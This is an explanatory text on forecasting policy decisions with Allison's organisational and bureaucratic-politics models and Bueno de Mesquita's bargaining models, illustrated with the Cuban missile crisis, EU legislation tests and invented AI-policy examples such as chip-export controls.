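Delaney's doubts about Chinese institutions and about hawks in Washington concern different problems. Leaders may agree on a policy that their agencies cannot carry out, or they may disagree about the policy itself. The political scientist Graham Allison built a model for each problem. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) applies both, along with the unitary-actor model, to the American blockade of Cuba. Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971 and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999.

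The organisational-process model attributes outcomes to agencies' standing routines and capacities, while the governmental-politics model attributes them to bargaining among officials with different interests and powers.

### One blockade, three explanations

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Most of the advisers he gathered, a group known as ExComm, at first wanted to bomb the sites. The question is why Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade, which he announced six days later.

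An analyst using the unitary-actor model compares the options by their consequences for the United States. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, while an air strike or an invasion would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have started a nuclear war. A blockade pressured the Soviet Union without an attack and left the next move to Moscow.

An analyst using the organisational-process model looks at what the armed services had ready. Kennedy was interested in a "surgical" strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. The Air Force's existing plan called for much heavier bombing, and its commanders could not promise to hit every missile. The Navy already had ships in the area and a plan for a blockade.

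In the governmental-politics explanation, inaction would have badly hurt Kennedy politically because Republicans had made Cuba an issue in that November's congressional elections. He had distrusted the CIA's advice since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. His brother Robert, who was attorney general, and his aide Theodore Sorensen came to favour the blockade, and he listened to them more than to the generals who wanted to bomb.

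All three explanations benefit from hindsight. A forecaster on 16 October would have been in a weaker position.

| Model | Evidence needed | Forecast on 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary actor | American aims, the military balance, likely Soviet replies | Pressure short of an attack, though a quick strike before the missiles were ready was also defensible |
| Organisational process | Contingency plans, deployments, training | Heavy bombing or a blockade, but no surgical strike |
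| Governmental politics | Who is in the room, what each wants, whom Kennedy trusts | An air strike if every adviser counts equally, perhaps something else if those closest to Kennedy object |

Together, these forecasts narrow the options but do not single out the blockade. Electoral politics made inaction unlikely, and the Air Force's plans made a surgical strike unlikely. Among the remaining options, the danger of nuclear war favoured the blockade. But historians still dispute the case. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that even the revised edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis.

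### How routines shape the next action

Allison built the organisational-process model of government from research on how people make decisions in offices and firms. Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that nobody can examine every alternative or gather all the information needed to compare them. People therefore search until they find an option that is good enough, which he later called "satisficing". Simon and James March later described organisations as responding to particular events with set programmes of action. In 1963 Richard Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who negotiate its goals and leave some disagreements unresolved.

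Suppose an AI system starts breaking into American hospital networks without being told to. Under the organisational model, the government first splits the problem among agencies. CISA helps secure the hospital networks, the FBI runs the criminal investigation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works out how to measure such behaviour in an AI system.

Each agency then applies a routine it already has. CISA issues an alert and tells federal bodies to patch the flaws, the FBI opens a case, and NIST asks for comments on a draft standard. Officials look for alternatives only if these steps clearly fail, and they settle on the first acceptable one. Perhaps nobody will ask whether the developer should have released the model, because none of these routines includes that question.

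The following year's actions will resemble this year's, since staff, budgets and legal powers change slowly.

The Soviet side of the missile crisis offers a similar case. Soviet crews built the Cuban sites in their characteristic pattern, which helped American analysts recognise them. Allison's explanation is that the crews may simply have been following their usual procedure. Bendor and Hammond (1992), who criticise Allison severely in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, find this explanation interesting but allow that the layout may have had sound engineering reasons.

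The model yields forecasts about AI that could turn out wrong. Those below cover December 2026 to November 2027.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| If Congress creates a new duty to deal with AI-enabled hacking or unsafe AI products, an existing cybersecurity or consumer-protection agency will lead | A new agency leads |
| If pre-release testing becomes compulsory, developers will have to give between 15 and 45 days' access, close to the voluntary scheme's maximum of 30 | A much shorter or longer period |
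| After a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, CISA's first public step will be an alert or a patching instruction | CISA first asks the developer to withdraw the model |

The first forecast is the safest and the least informative. New agencies are rare and expensive, so a forecaster using the unitary-actor model would probably agree with it. Trump's June order fits it too, since it relied on existing agencies, but the order came before the forecast. The second forecast distinguishes the models better, because a government that had become much more afraid of AI would have reason to demand more than 45 days, whereas agencies that had built their procedures around 30 days would tend to keep them.

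A government's response to AI depends on its administrative capacity as well as its routines. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that a country's success in AI will depend partly on how well its government rebuilds its administration around the technology. In McBride's view, the United States leads in AI models but has no clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy, and its federal structure makes one harder to develop. China has an effective digital government and experience exporting such systems.

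A government's capacity matters mainly for forecasts of implementation, because two governments could adopt the same testing rule and one could enforce it months earlier. But McBride gives no measure of capacity for estimating the delay. A government that delivers digital services well may still lack the specialists to test an advanced model.

### Simple rules and unpredictable agencies

Bendor and Hammond object most strongly to the idea that an agency with simple rules will behave predictably. Their example is a rule in which each new value is 3.7 × x × (1 − x), where x is the previous value. Starting from 0.40, it produces 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44 and 0.91. The sequence looks random, although the rule involves no chance.

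They do not claim that any agency follows this rule. A more lifelike example concerns an official who has two methods and becomes more inclined to use one after it succeeds and less inclined after it fails. If the first method works 80% of the time and the second 60%, the official never settles on the better one. In the long run, the share of decisions in which the official uses the first is

(1 − 0.6) / [(1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.6)] = 0.67.

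Someone who always predicted "the same as last time" would sometimes be wrong, even though the official's way of learning had not changed.

Large rulebooks create a more practical difficulty, because a forecaster has to know which rule officials will apply. Officials could treat the attack on the hospitals as a crime, a software flaw or a defective product, and each choice would lead to a different response. To be useful, a forecast has to name the routine beforehand, because it is easy to say afterwards that the response followed one.

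Bendor and Hammond also think Allison judged routines too harshly. Simon had valued them because they free people to concentrate on what is new, and Kennedy could not have mounted a blockade if the Navy had needed to invent every procedure that week.

An organisation can also be more reliable than its parts. When the Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work independently on a key component. If three teams each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The same arithmetic would apply to three teams testing an AI model for a dangerous ability, provided their methods did not tend to miss the same things. A forecaster therefore has no reason to assume that agencies following routines will perform badly.

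### Who bargains, and under which procedure

To use the governmental-politics model, a forecaster must identify the participants, what each wants, how much influence each has, and the procedure that turns their choices into a decision. For an American order on AI testing, the participants might include the NSA, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, White House advisers and the president. An NSA official may worry most about being blamed for a cyberattack, and a Commerce official about complaints from companies. Their influence can come from legal authority, expert knowledge, access to the president or allies in Congress. Some forecasters convert this information into numbers, but a forecaster can also reason about it in words.

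Procedure can change the result even if everyone's views stay the same, since opponents have many more chances to stop a law than an executive order.

The shape of the hierarchy matters too, and Bendor and Hammond criticise Allison for neglecting it. They cite Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defence budget. One reform plan would have put all forces for all-out war under a single command. The Air Force and the Navy would still have argued about whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea, but inside that command and under different political conditions. Similarly, if Congress moved all AI testing into the NSA, a dispute over how much to publish might never leave the agency. With testing split between the NSA and Commerce, the same dispute could reach the White House.

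A forecaster could test the model on AI policy in several ways:

- When several departments must approve an AI order, the signed text will impose weaker duties than the first leaked draft. The June order fits, but the test needs new cases.
- When someone new takes over an office, their public statements on compulsory testing will move towards those of their predecessor.
- AI bills that House leaders send to several committees will reach a floor vote less often than bills sent to one. Bills that go to several committees are often broader and more controversial, so the comparison should be between bills of similar scope.

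### Whether office predicts opinion

The forecast about new office-holders depends on Allison's best-known proposition, "Where you stand depends on where you sit." An agency probably influences its officials' views, because they rely on it for information and staff, and their superiors judge them by its results.

The proposition faces several objections as a general rule. Bendor and Hammond point out that Allison lists many other influences, including personality, past commitments and personal debts. Some important participants have no agency to represent. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, at first took a fairly mild line on Cuba, while many of his uniformed subordinates were hawkish. Also in 1992, the political scientist David Welch argued that office is an unreliable guide to what officials think.

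Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the broader claim that policy reflects officials' parochial interests and relative power. The test case, the composition of the US fleet, should have favoured the claim. Aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers form rival communities in the Navy, and its top officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of them. If parochial interests drove policy, spending and shipbuilding should have shifted towards the chief's own community, but Rhodes found that they did not.

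This result is important because the governmental-politics model failed where its supporters would have expected it to succeed. It does not settle whether office shapes opinion, because all the chiefs held the same office and differed in their career backgrounds. A chief could also have favoured his own community and lost the argument to Congress or the secretary of defence. The finding counts most heavily against forecasts that infer the outcome directly from one powerful official's background.

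A weaker version of Allison's proposition can still help a forecaster. Suppose half of all senior officials favour compulsory testing, but 70% of those in security agencies do. Knowing that an unfamiliar official works in a security agency raises the probability that they favour testing from 50% to 70%. A forecaster who predicted that all such officials favour it would still be wrong about three in ten, and should rely more on anything an official has said or done about testing.

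### When the president decides

Stephen Krasner and Robert Art, two early critics, questioned whether presidents bargain with their subordinates at all. Krasner argued that a president chooses the heads of the main departments, who therefore tend to share his values. The president can compel officials to give him alternatives when an issue interests him, and they try to anticipate his wishes when it does not. Art pointed to the American interventions in Korea and the Dominican Republic, where the president's advisers agreed that force was necessary. Art added that disagreement among advisers can give the president more freedom, because he can choose the side he prefers.

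Bendor and Hammond apply this criticism to the missile crisis. They see little sign of deals or compromises in ExComm, and no evidence that Kennedy wanted something other than the blockade. His advisers may have been arguing about facts. People who share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it can try to persuade one another, and are less likely to need concessions than people with different aims.

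The distinction is useful for AI policy. Two officials who both want to prevent cyberattacks may disagree about whether a 30-day test would find anything. A convincing trial of the test could lead them to agree. But if one of them mainly wants to protect companies from delay, the same trial may not change that official's position.

Presidential control also varies. A president may have to bargain with subordinates who have strong allies in Congress, and may never hear of a problem that subordinates keep to themselves. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study in which Wilfrid Kohl compared several models of foreign policymaking and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. Hoyt similarly defends Allison's approach, proposing conditions under which it applies and arguing that the missile crisis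 was a poor test of it.

For AI policy, this suggests using different models for different parts of the same decision. Trump personally decided whether to sign the testing order, but he probably didn't work out the technical threshold for hacking ability himself. Even a decision that belongs to the president alone can depend on an adviser. David Sacks's call, for example, may have stopped the May signing.

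### Loose derivations and an unfair contest

Bendor and Hammond's most fundamental criticism of Allison is that many of his propositions do not follow from his assumptions. They classify models by how many people decide, whether those people share goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Allison's organisational-process and governmental-politics models can fall into the same category, in which many imperfectly rational people pursue conflicting goals. When they do, a successful prediction may support either model.

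Officials might have settled on the 30-day access period, for example, as a compromise between people who wanted the May draft's 90 days and those who wanted none, or because the agencies' existing tests take about a month. A forecaster can tell these explanations apart only in a situation where they lead to different predictions. If the main opponents of testing left the government and nothing else changed, a compromise period should get longer, while one based on the length of the tests should stay near 30 days.

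The governmental-politics model is especially hard to refute because it includes so many factors that an analyst can always find one, such as a personality or an old grudge, to account for the result. Bendor and Hammond would use fewer factors, perhaps only the domestic political environment and the relations between superiors and subordinates. A forecaster should write down the participants and their influence beforehand, as with a state's inferred aims.

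They also argue that Allison's unitary-actor model was too crude to give the other two real competition, because it left out uncertainty and the rival's reactions. In one of their examples, the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba while the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. These are the American payoffs:

| | Soviet Union installs missiles | Soviet Union does not |
|---|---|---|
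| Intensive inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if inspection is casual, and the United States wants to inspect closely only if missiles are coming. Neither can settle on a predictable choice, so in equilibrium both choose at random. If q is the probability that the Soviet Union installs missiles, the United States is indifferent between the two kinds of inspection when

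q − (1 − q) = −q + 2(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.6. The best available forecast would then be 60%, even for someone who knew everything about both governments' aims. A surprising move by a foreign state is therefore weak evidence that its officials are divided.

### Information that outsiders lack

Another objection is that disaggregated models require facts nobody outside the government has. Allison lacked such facts about the Soviet Union. In 1971 he guessed that Khrushchev had been advised by a group like ExComm and named its likely members, but Soviet records released later did not support the list. He also guessed that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and later evidence confirmed it. He did better at inferring a bargain between the two governments than at inferring who had taken part on the Soviet side. Two guesses cannot establish a general rule, but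 AI forecasters face the same temptation to name plausible participants in meetings they cannot observe.

The objection applies less to the organisational-process model, which relies more on public records such as budgets. In the governmental-politics model, errors in guessing officials' preferences and influence can cancel out the benefit of the extra detail. A reasonable compromise is to model only the internal disagreements for which there is direct evidence, such as a public dispute or a leaked draft.

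### Whether authoritarian states are closer to unitary

Research on China in the 1980s gives forecasters reasons to doubt that authoritarian states behave as single actors, even though no opposition party or independent court can block the leader. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy policy, including the long dispute over the Three Gorges dam, and found that large projects needed support from many ministries and provinces. A ministry and a province held the same rank, so neither could give the other binding orders, and they had to bargain or pass the dispute upwards. David Lampton also found extensive bargaining in Chinese policymaking. This pattern is usually called "fragmented authoritarianism".

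That research dealt mainly with economic policy, so it is weaker evidence about military and security decisions. Xi Jinping has concentrated authority since then. In 2018 the Communist Party upgraded several of its leading groups, including those for cybersecurity and foreign affairs, to commissions, which Xi heads. In 2023 it added a Central Science and Technology Commission. These commissions can settle disputes that ministries might once have prolonged for years, but they still depend on ministries to write detailed rules and on local officials to enforce many of them.

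China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) show why outsiders find it hard to judge how much has changed. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on its own in April, and seven agencies jointly issued a softer final version in July. The draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data were accurate, while the final rules required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Economic ministries may have forced the change, or the Cyberspace Administration may have accepted companies' objections, and the published texts fit both explanations.

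Concentrated power does not necessarily make a government easier to predict. In December 2022, China abandoned most of its strict Covid controls within weeks, after keeping them for nearly three years. A forecaster who correctly assumed that Xi Jinping would make the decision still had to predict when he would change course.

The number of people with a real say in a decision seems to depend on the issue as well as the type of regime. Kennedy had more personal control over the blockade than Chinese leaders in the 1980s appear to have had over major energy projects. For China today, the unitary-actor model is most plausible for choices that Xi makes himself, such as whether to accept an international agreement on AI. Models that treat the state as many organisations and officials should do better on technical standards and local enforcement. If that is right, ministries will quickly adopt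 the same public line once Xi has endorsed a policy on AI risk, but provinces will differ in how strictly they apply it. Prolonged public disagreement among ministries after his endorsement, or nearly uniform enforcement across provinces, would be evidence against using the models in this way.

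## Turning factions into a numerical forecast

To turn a list of officials and their views into a forecast, an analyst has to combine the views. An analyst who does this by intuition may arrive at whatever outcome seemed likely at the start. Since the 1980s some political scientists have instead used a formula, which takes numbers for what each participant wants, how much power they have and how much they care.

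### Scoring the participants

A participant's position is the outcome it wants, placed on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. Its influence is its power to affect the outcome, often measured against the strongest participant, who gets 1.0. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita defines influence as the power to persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Participants don't try that hard on every issue, so the forecaster multiplies each one's influence by its salience, which is the share of that influence, from 0 to 1, that it will use on the issue.

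Even placing an outcome on the scale requires judgement. In 1997 EU governments argued about when a recession should excuse a country from the limit on budget deficits. Germany and the Netherlands wanted an automatic exemption only if the economy shrank by at least 2% in a year. Belgium, France and Italy wanted ministers to decide case by case. The final regulation contained the 2% threshold but also let ministers excuse milder recessions. A careful reader would therefore score the outcome at about 50, although the threshold alone would suggest 100, a full German and Dutch victory.

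Influence is harder to score. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reports a survey of fifteen practitioners who rated each member state's power on a scale of 0 to 100. Their ratings ranged from 45 to 100 for Germany and from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg. Some of them may have had different policy areas in mind, but a forecaster who consulted only one of them would not have known the extent of the disagreement.

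Analysts can sometimes infer salience from behaviour. A government that makes the effort to record an objection probably cares more about the issue than one that accepts the common text.

### An invented chip-export decision

The compromise model is a forecast equal to the average of the participants' positions, weighted by influence and salience:

Forecast = Σ (influence × salience × position) / Σ (influence × salience)

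Suppose the US government has to decide which AI chips American firms may sell to China, and its options lie on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 100 (unrestricted sale). All the numbers here are invented.

| Participant | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 60 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 36.0 |
| Security officials | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
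| Commerce Department | 70 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 24.5 |
| Chip firm | 100 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 40.0 |
| Legislators | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | 2.00 | 106.0 |

The forecast is 106 / 2, or 53. That number is useful only if the analyst has said beforehand which policies the points on the scale stand for. A score of 50 might mean licensed sales of chips one generation behind the best.

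If the president's position moves to 90 and nothing else changes, the total in the last column rises to 124 and the forecast to 62. The president holds 30% of the total weight, so a 30-point shift in his position moves the forecast by 9 points.

A mistake about someone's weight matters most when that person's position is far from the forecast. Raising the president's salience from 0.6 to 1.0 moves the forecast only from 53 to 54, because his position is close to 53. Leaving out the chip firm lowers the forecast from 53 to 41. An analyst with limited time should therefore check that no participant with an extreme position is missing before refining the scores of those in the middle.

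Using an average has a theoretical justification. If each participant's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between its position and the outcome, the weighted average of the positions minimises the weighted total of dissatisfaction. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén add in *Evidence with insight* that, under similar assumptions, the formula approximates the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement.

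As long as the weights and positions stay fixed, a unitary-actor model that gave the government the single aim of 53 would forecast equally well. But a forecaster who learns that the president has moved to 90 needs the scores for each participant to work out that the new forecast is 62.

### Challenges and concessions

Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model, which he applied to Iranian politics in a 1984 article, adds threats and concessions to the compromise model. Each participant considers the others in turn and decides whether to challenge each one's position.

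If A challenges B, the model assumes that B resists with a probability equal to B's salience, S, and otherwise gives in. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on how much support each side can expect from the other participants. The expected value of a challenge to A is

EU(challenge) = S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win).

If A leaves B alone, B has a 50% chance of staying where it is and a 50% chance of drifting towards the weighted median, the position with half the total weight on each side. In the chip case, the weighted median is the president's position, 60.

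A simplified calculation shows how the Commerce Department, at 70, might decide whether to challenge the security officials, at 10. Each participant values an outcome at 1 − d/100, where d is the outcome's distance from the participant's position. The other participants back the closer side, with a strength proportional to their weight and to how much closer that side is. The president and the chip firm support Commerce, and the legislators support the security officials. Commerce's side has a strength of 69 against 39, so P is 69/(69 + 39), or 64%.

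The security officials have a salience of 0.9, so challenging them is worth 0.9 × (0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 1, or 0.81, to Commerce. Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.65, if they drift all the way to the median. Commerce challenges them because that option is worth more.

The security officials would probably lose a contest, but the same calculation gives them 0.73 for a challenge and 0.45 for doing nothing. They gain from the 30% chance that Commerce does not care enough to resist. A forecaster using this model would therefore expect an open dispute between the security officials and Commerce, but would have no reason to predict one from the figure of 53.

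The 2011 model replaces this single choice with a longer game. One participant makes a proposal, and the other can accept it, make a counter-offer or try to coerce the proposer. Neither knows whether the other would rather coerce than compromise, or whether it would fight back if coerced. Each starts by giving these possibilities a 50% chance and revises the estimate after seeing what the other does. Five participants play 20 games in every round, because each pair plays twice, with each participant making the proposal once.

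The new model also needs a fourth score, which Bueno de Mesquita calls resolve. Despite the name, a higher score means more willingness to compromise. A participant at 0 will not compromise at all, and one at 100 will accept any outcome to get an agreement. Unless coercion succeeds, a proposal counts only if its distance from the recipient's position, as a percentage of the whole range of positions, is below the recipient's score. If Commerce proposed 40 to the security officials, the distance would be 30 points out of a range of 95, or 32%. The proposal would count if the officials' score were 50 but not if it were 20.

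After each round, every participant moves to the average of the credible proposals it has received, weighted by influence and salience. Participants' influence, salience and resolve can also change. The game stops when another round would leave the average participant worse off. The forecast is the weighted average of the credible proposals, smoothed over neighbouring rounds, so this much more elaborate model still uses a version of the compromise formula.

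*Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) uses an invented example to show that a change in beliefs about an opponent can abruptly change behaviour. A militant group values a deal with the government at 100, being ignored or suppressed at 0, and another attack at 40. If the group thinks the government is equally likely to compromise or to suppress it, seeking a deal is worth 50, so it negotiates. The government then vows never to negotiate, and the group raises its estimate of the probability of suppression to 70%. Seeking a deal is now worth 30, so the group attacks. The compromise model would give the same forecast before and after the vow, because nobody's position, influence or salience has changed.

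This extra detail depends on rules of thumb. Bueno de Mesquita calls the stopping rule arbitrary, and he also chooses the rules for estimating costs and for changing the inputs between rounds. The rounds have no fixed length, so he asks experts how much time passes between them.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The expected-utility model is reputed to be right about 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, who evaluated the CIA's use of the model in an article published in a 1995 book about the agency. The CIA called the model Policon. Bueno de Mesquita says Feder's evaluations covered more than 1,700 cases, but he concedes that most published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. His summary of Feder is second-hand, and he has an interest in the result, but it is more informative than the 90% figure alone.

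| What counted as accurate | Model | CIA analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "On target": near the actual outcome | About 90% | About 90% |
| "Bull's eye": exactly right | About 60% | About 30% |

The analysts in the last column also supplied the model's inputs. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out in 2002 that the analysts had matched the model's 90%. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out the bull's eyes, and that the model was right in the cases where it disagreed with them.

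Green's point undermines the popular claim, because a 90% success rate isn't evidence for a model if people without it did equally well. The second row is better evidence for the model. The same people's knowledge went into both forecasts, so the model seems to have combined that knowledge better than they did.

It is hard to judge how much better without knowing how close a forecast had to be to count as "near". If it had to be within 25 points, a forecast of 53 would be on target for any outcome between 28 and 78, which is half the scale. The figures also don't show how a plain average of the analysts' inputs would have performed. If that average had also hit the bull's eye 60% of the time, the challenges and concessions would have added nothing.

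### Tests on European Union laws

Researchers made that comparison with EU legislation. For a 2006 book, *The European Union Decides*, a team collected data on 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. For each issue, they scored the final outcome and any positions taken by the Commission, the European Parliament and the 15 countries that were then members. Christopher Achen, whose work on treating a divided government as one actor came up earlier, compared the models' forecasts in the book's chapter *Evaluating political decision-making models*.

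The book's models fall into two main families. Procedural models predict the outcome from the formal rules, such as who may propose a law, who may amend it and how many votes it needs. Bargaining models assume that participants reach an informal deal before they vote. In the closing chapter, Schneider and colleagues report that bargaining models were more accurate, and that models combining the two approaches did worse the more procedure they included. The compromise model was the most accurate. Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model did only slightly better than the procedural models, although it had matched the compromise model in a smaller trial in 1994.

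Bueno de Mesquita later ran his old and new models on the same data. The next table gives the results when every participant has equal influence. Each figure is the distance in points between forecast and outcome.

| Method | Mean error, 162 issues | Median error, 162 issues | Mean error, 37 issues with no existing policy | Mean error, 9 further issues with data on resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
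| Average position, weighted by salience | 22.5 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
| Median position | 28.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Expected-utility model | 30.2 | 20.5 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| 2011 model | 22.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

On the full set, the 2011 model and the simple average perform almost equally well. Bueno de Mesquita argues that this test is unfair because his models are meant for disputes in which participants may coerce one another, while EU governments meet repeatedly and mostly cooperate. The 37 issues where the EU had no earlier policy to fall back on should be more like such disputes, and on those the 2011 model's mean error is 2.5 points lower than the simple average's.

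The model did best on the nine issues for which experts had also scored resolve. But when Bueno de Mesquita set every resolve score to 50, the mean error on those issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2, nearly twice the error of the simple average. The model's advantage on these issues therefore depends on resolve scores, which outsiders would find very hard to estimate, and nine issues are too few to show how well experts can usually provide them.

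Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, tested further bargaining models on the 66 proposals. The most accurate was a version of the Nash bargaining solution that took salience into account, with a mean error of 19.5 points according to Bueno de Mesquita. Models that included participants' power resources were less accurate on average, although their point forecasts were relatively precise. These results may not be directly comparable with Achen's. Golub objects that Schneider, Finke and Bailer filled in missing positions with estimates, and suspects that Bueno de Mesquita did the same.

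### Why an average is hard to beat

Weighting an average by the participants' power can make little difference. In the chip case, the plain average of the five positions is 49, four points below the weighted forecast. In the 2006 tests, according to Golub, the plain average was as accurate as the compromise model when it used formal voting power to measure influence. One likely reason is that voting power is a poor measure of influence. Studies of who gets their way in the EU have mostly found that countries with more votes do no better than countries with fewer.

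Schneider and colleagues argue that procedural models are weak because EU officials generally seek everyone's agreement, even when the rules let a majority decide. The majority makes concessions to a government in the minority because it may need that government's support on a later vote. Outcomes therefore tend to fall between the governments' positions, as an average of those positions also does. Models that treat each vote as a separate contest, or that rely heavily on threats, miss these concessions.

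An average also avoids the largest possible errors. If the outcome is 0, a forecast of 53 misses by 53 points, while a forecast of 100 misses by the whole scale. However, an average is rarely exactly right when there are only two realistic options.

In 35 disputes over the EU's budget rules between 1997 and 2013, the compromise model had the lowest mean error, 18.5 points, and the plain average came close with 20.3. A procedural model that assumed the existing rule would continue if governments failed to agree had a mean error of 31.4. Another version, which assumed that failure would be so damaging that nobody would hold out for the old rule, had a mean error of 20.0. Its assumption was realistic because a failed reform during the debt crisis could have delayed bailouts and put the euro at risk. This version was closer than the compromise model on 18 issues, further away on 11 and level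 on six, but when it was wrong, it missed by more.

Procedure can therefore help a forecaster who knows what will happen without an agreement. In the chip case, the forecaster would want to know which export rule stays in force while the officials argue, and whom it would hurt.

### How large the errors are

The compromise model did best in these comparisons, but that does not make it accurate. Golub puts its typical error in the 2006 tests at 17 to 27 points, depending on the voting rule and the Parliament's role. For a rough comparison, someone who always predicted 50 would miss by 25 points on average if outcomes were spread evenly along the scale.

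To find out how much of the error came from wrong influence scores, Golub then searched for the scores that would bring the compromise model closest to the known outcomes. Trying every combination for 17 participants would have taken a supercomputer about 100,000 years, even with only 41 possible scores each. He instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a set of candidate solutions, discards the worst, recombines the best and makes small random changes.

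| Voting rule and Parliament's role | Issues | Error with formal voting power | Error with scores inside the experts' range | Error with the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, Parliament consulted | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Unanimity, Parliament consulted | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Majority vote, Parliament decides jointly | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Unanimity, Parliament decides jointly | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

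This test heavily favours the model because it fits the scores to outcomes that were already known. In the last row, the algorithm had 17 adjustable scores to fit only 12 outcomes, so the low error there means little. Yet for the two majority procedures, which cover most of the issues, the best possible scores still leave an error of about 20 points. Those scores also imply that France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had no influence over laws decided jointly with the Parliament by majority vote. Golub concludes that the fault may lie in the model or in the data, and better estimates of influence would not fix either.

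These errors can be used to convert the chip forecast into a probability. On the 162 issues, the salience-weighted average had a mean error of 22.5 points, and the standard deviation of the errors was 25.5, which gives a root-mean-square error of √(22.5² + 25.5²), or 34 points. If outcomes are normally distributed around the forecast with that spread, a forecast of 53 means a 54% chance that the outcome will be above 50, and a forecast of 62 means a 64% chance. The president's large change of mind therefore raises the probability by only ten percentage points.

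If the model were as accurate as the 2011 model on its nine best-documented issues, the spread would be 12 points and the two probabilities would be 60% and 84%. Reporting only "53" or "62" hides this difference, so the number should come with an error estimate from comparable past forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita also recommends running a model many times with slightly different inputs and reporting the range of results. The range shows how sensitive the forecast is to mistakes in the scores, but it will be too narrow if the model itself is wrong.

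### Experts who already sense the answer

The people who score the participants usually have an opinion about what will happen, and it can affect their scores. Suppose one expert expects loose chip controls and therefore rates the chip firm's influence at 0.8 and the security officials' at 0.3. The forecast becomes 65. A colleague who expects strict controls gives the firm 0.2 and the officials 0.8, which produces 43, so each expert gets a forecast that matches what they already expected.

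Feder's comparison suggests that the model did more than return the analysts' hunches, since it hit the bull's eye twice as often as they did. The analysts may have known a great deal about each faction without being able to work out the combined result. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the model's success came from its formula and how much came from analysts who already had a fairly good idea of the outcome.

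Forecasters can reduce the problem by having one group score positions from public statements and another score influence, without either knowing the other's numbers. Influence scores can also come from an earlier decision involving the same people. Before the outcome is known, forecasters should record all the scores, along with the experts' own forecasts and the plain average of the positions. The model is worth the extra work only if it beats both the experts' forecasts and the average over a series of cases.

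### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

Governments and companies have paid for many of the forecasts made with these models and have little reason to publish the failures. In a freedom-of-information request titled *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, McKelvey asked the CIA for the source code, manuals and studies of Policon and a related program called FACTIONS. The answer was due in November 2021, but the request's public page still listed it as awaiting a response after that date. Without the full list of forecasts, outsiders can't calculate a Brier score or check whether the published successes are typical.

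The secrecy is only partial. Bueno de Mesquita has put versions of the 2011 model online for students and researchers, and he has published forecasts of foreign-policy questions that were still open at the time. His EU tests use data that other scholars can examine, which allowed Golub to question them. But the 2011 paper does not give every rule for costs and for changes between rounds, so a reader could not rebuild the model from the paper alone. By contrast, anyone with the scores can check the compromise model's arithmetic.

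### From Brussels to a security decision

The EU tests took place under unusually good conditions. The treaties specify who takes part and what votes they have, and the negotiations leave a record of drafts and amendments. The models also treat each country as a single actor, so the researchers did not have to score the ministries and lobbyists behind its position. For a decision about chip exports, the forecaster would have to decide whether the firm belongs on the list of actors. In the invented example, that choice alone moves the forecast by 12 points.

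Bueno de Mesquita would expect his models to do better on security policy, where threats are more common, than on EU legislation. Results on the 37 EU issues without an existing policy slightly support this, but those issues concerned European laws, not secret decisions about a rival power. He also warns that the models are less reliable when participants trade concessions across issues. A president might allow chip sales in return for a Chinese concession on something else, and positions on the chip scale would not show the bargain.

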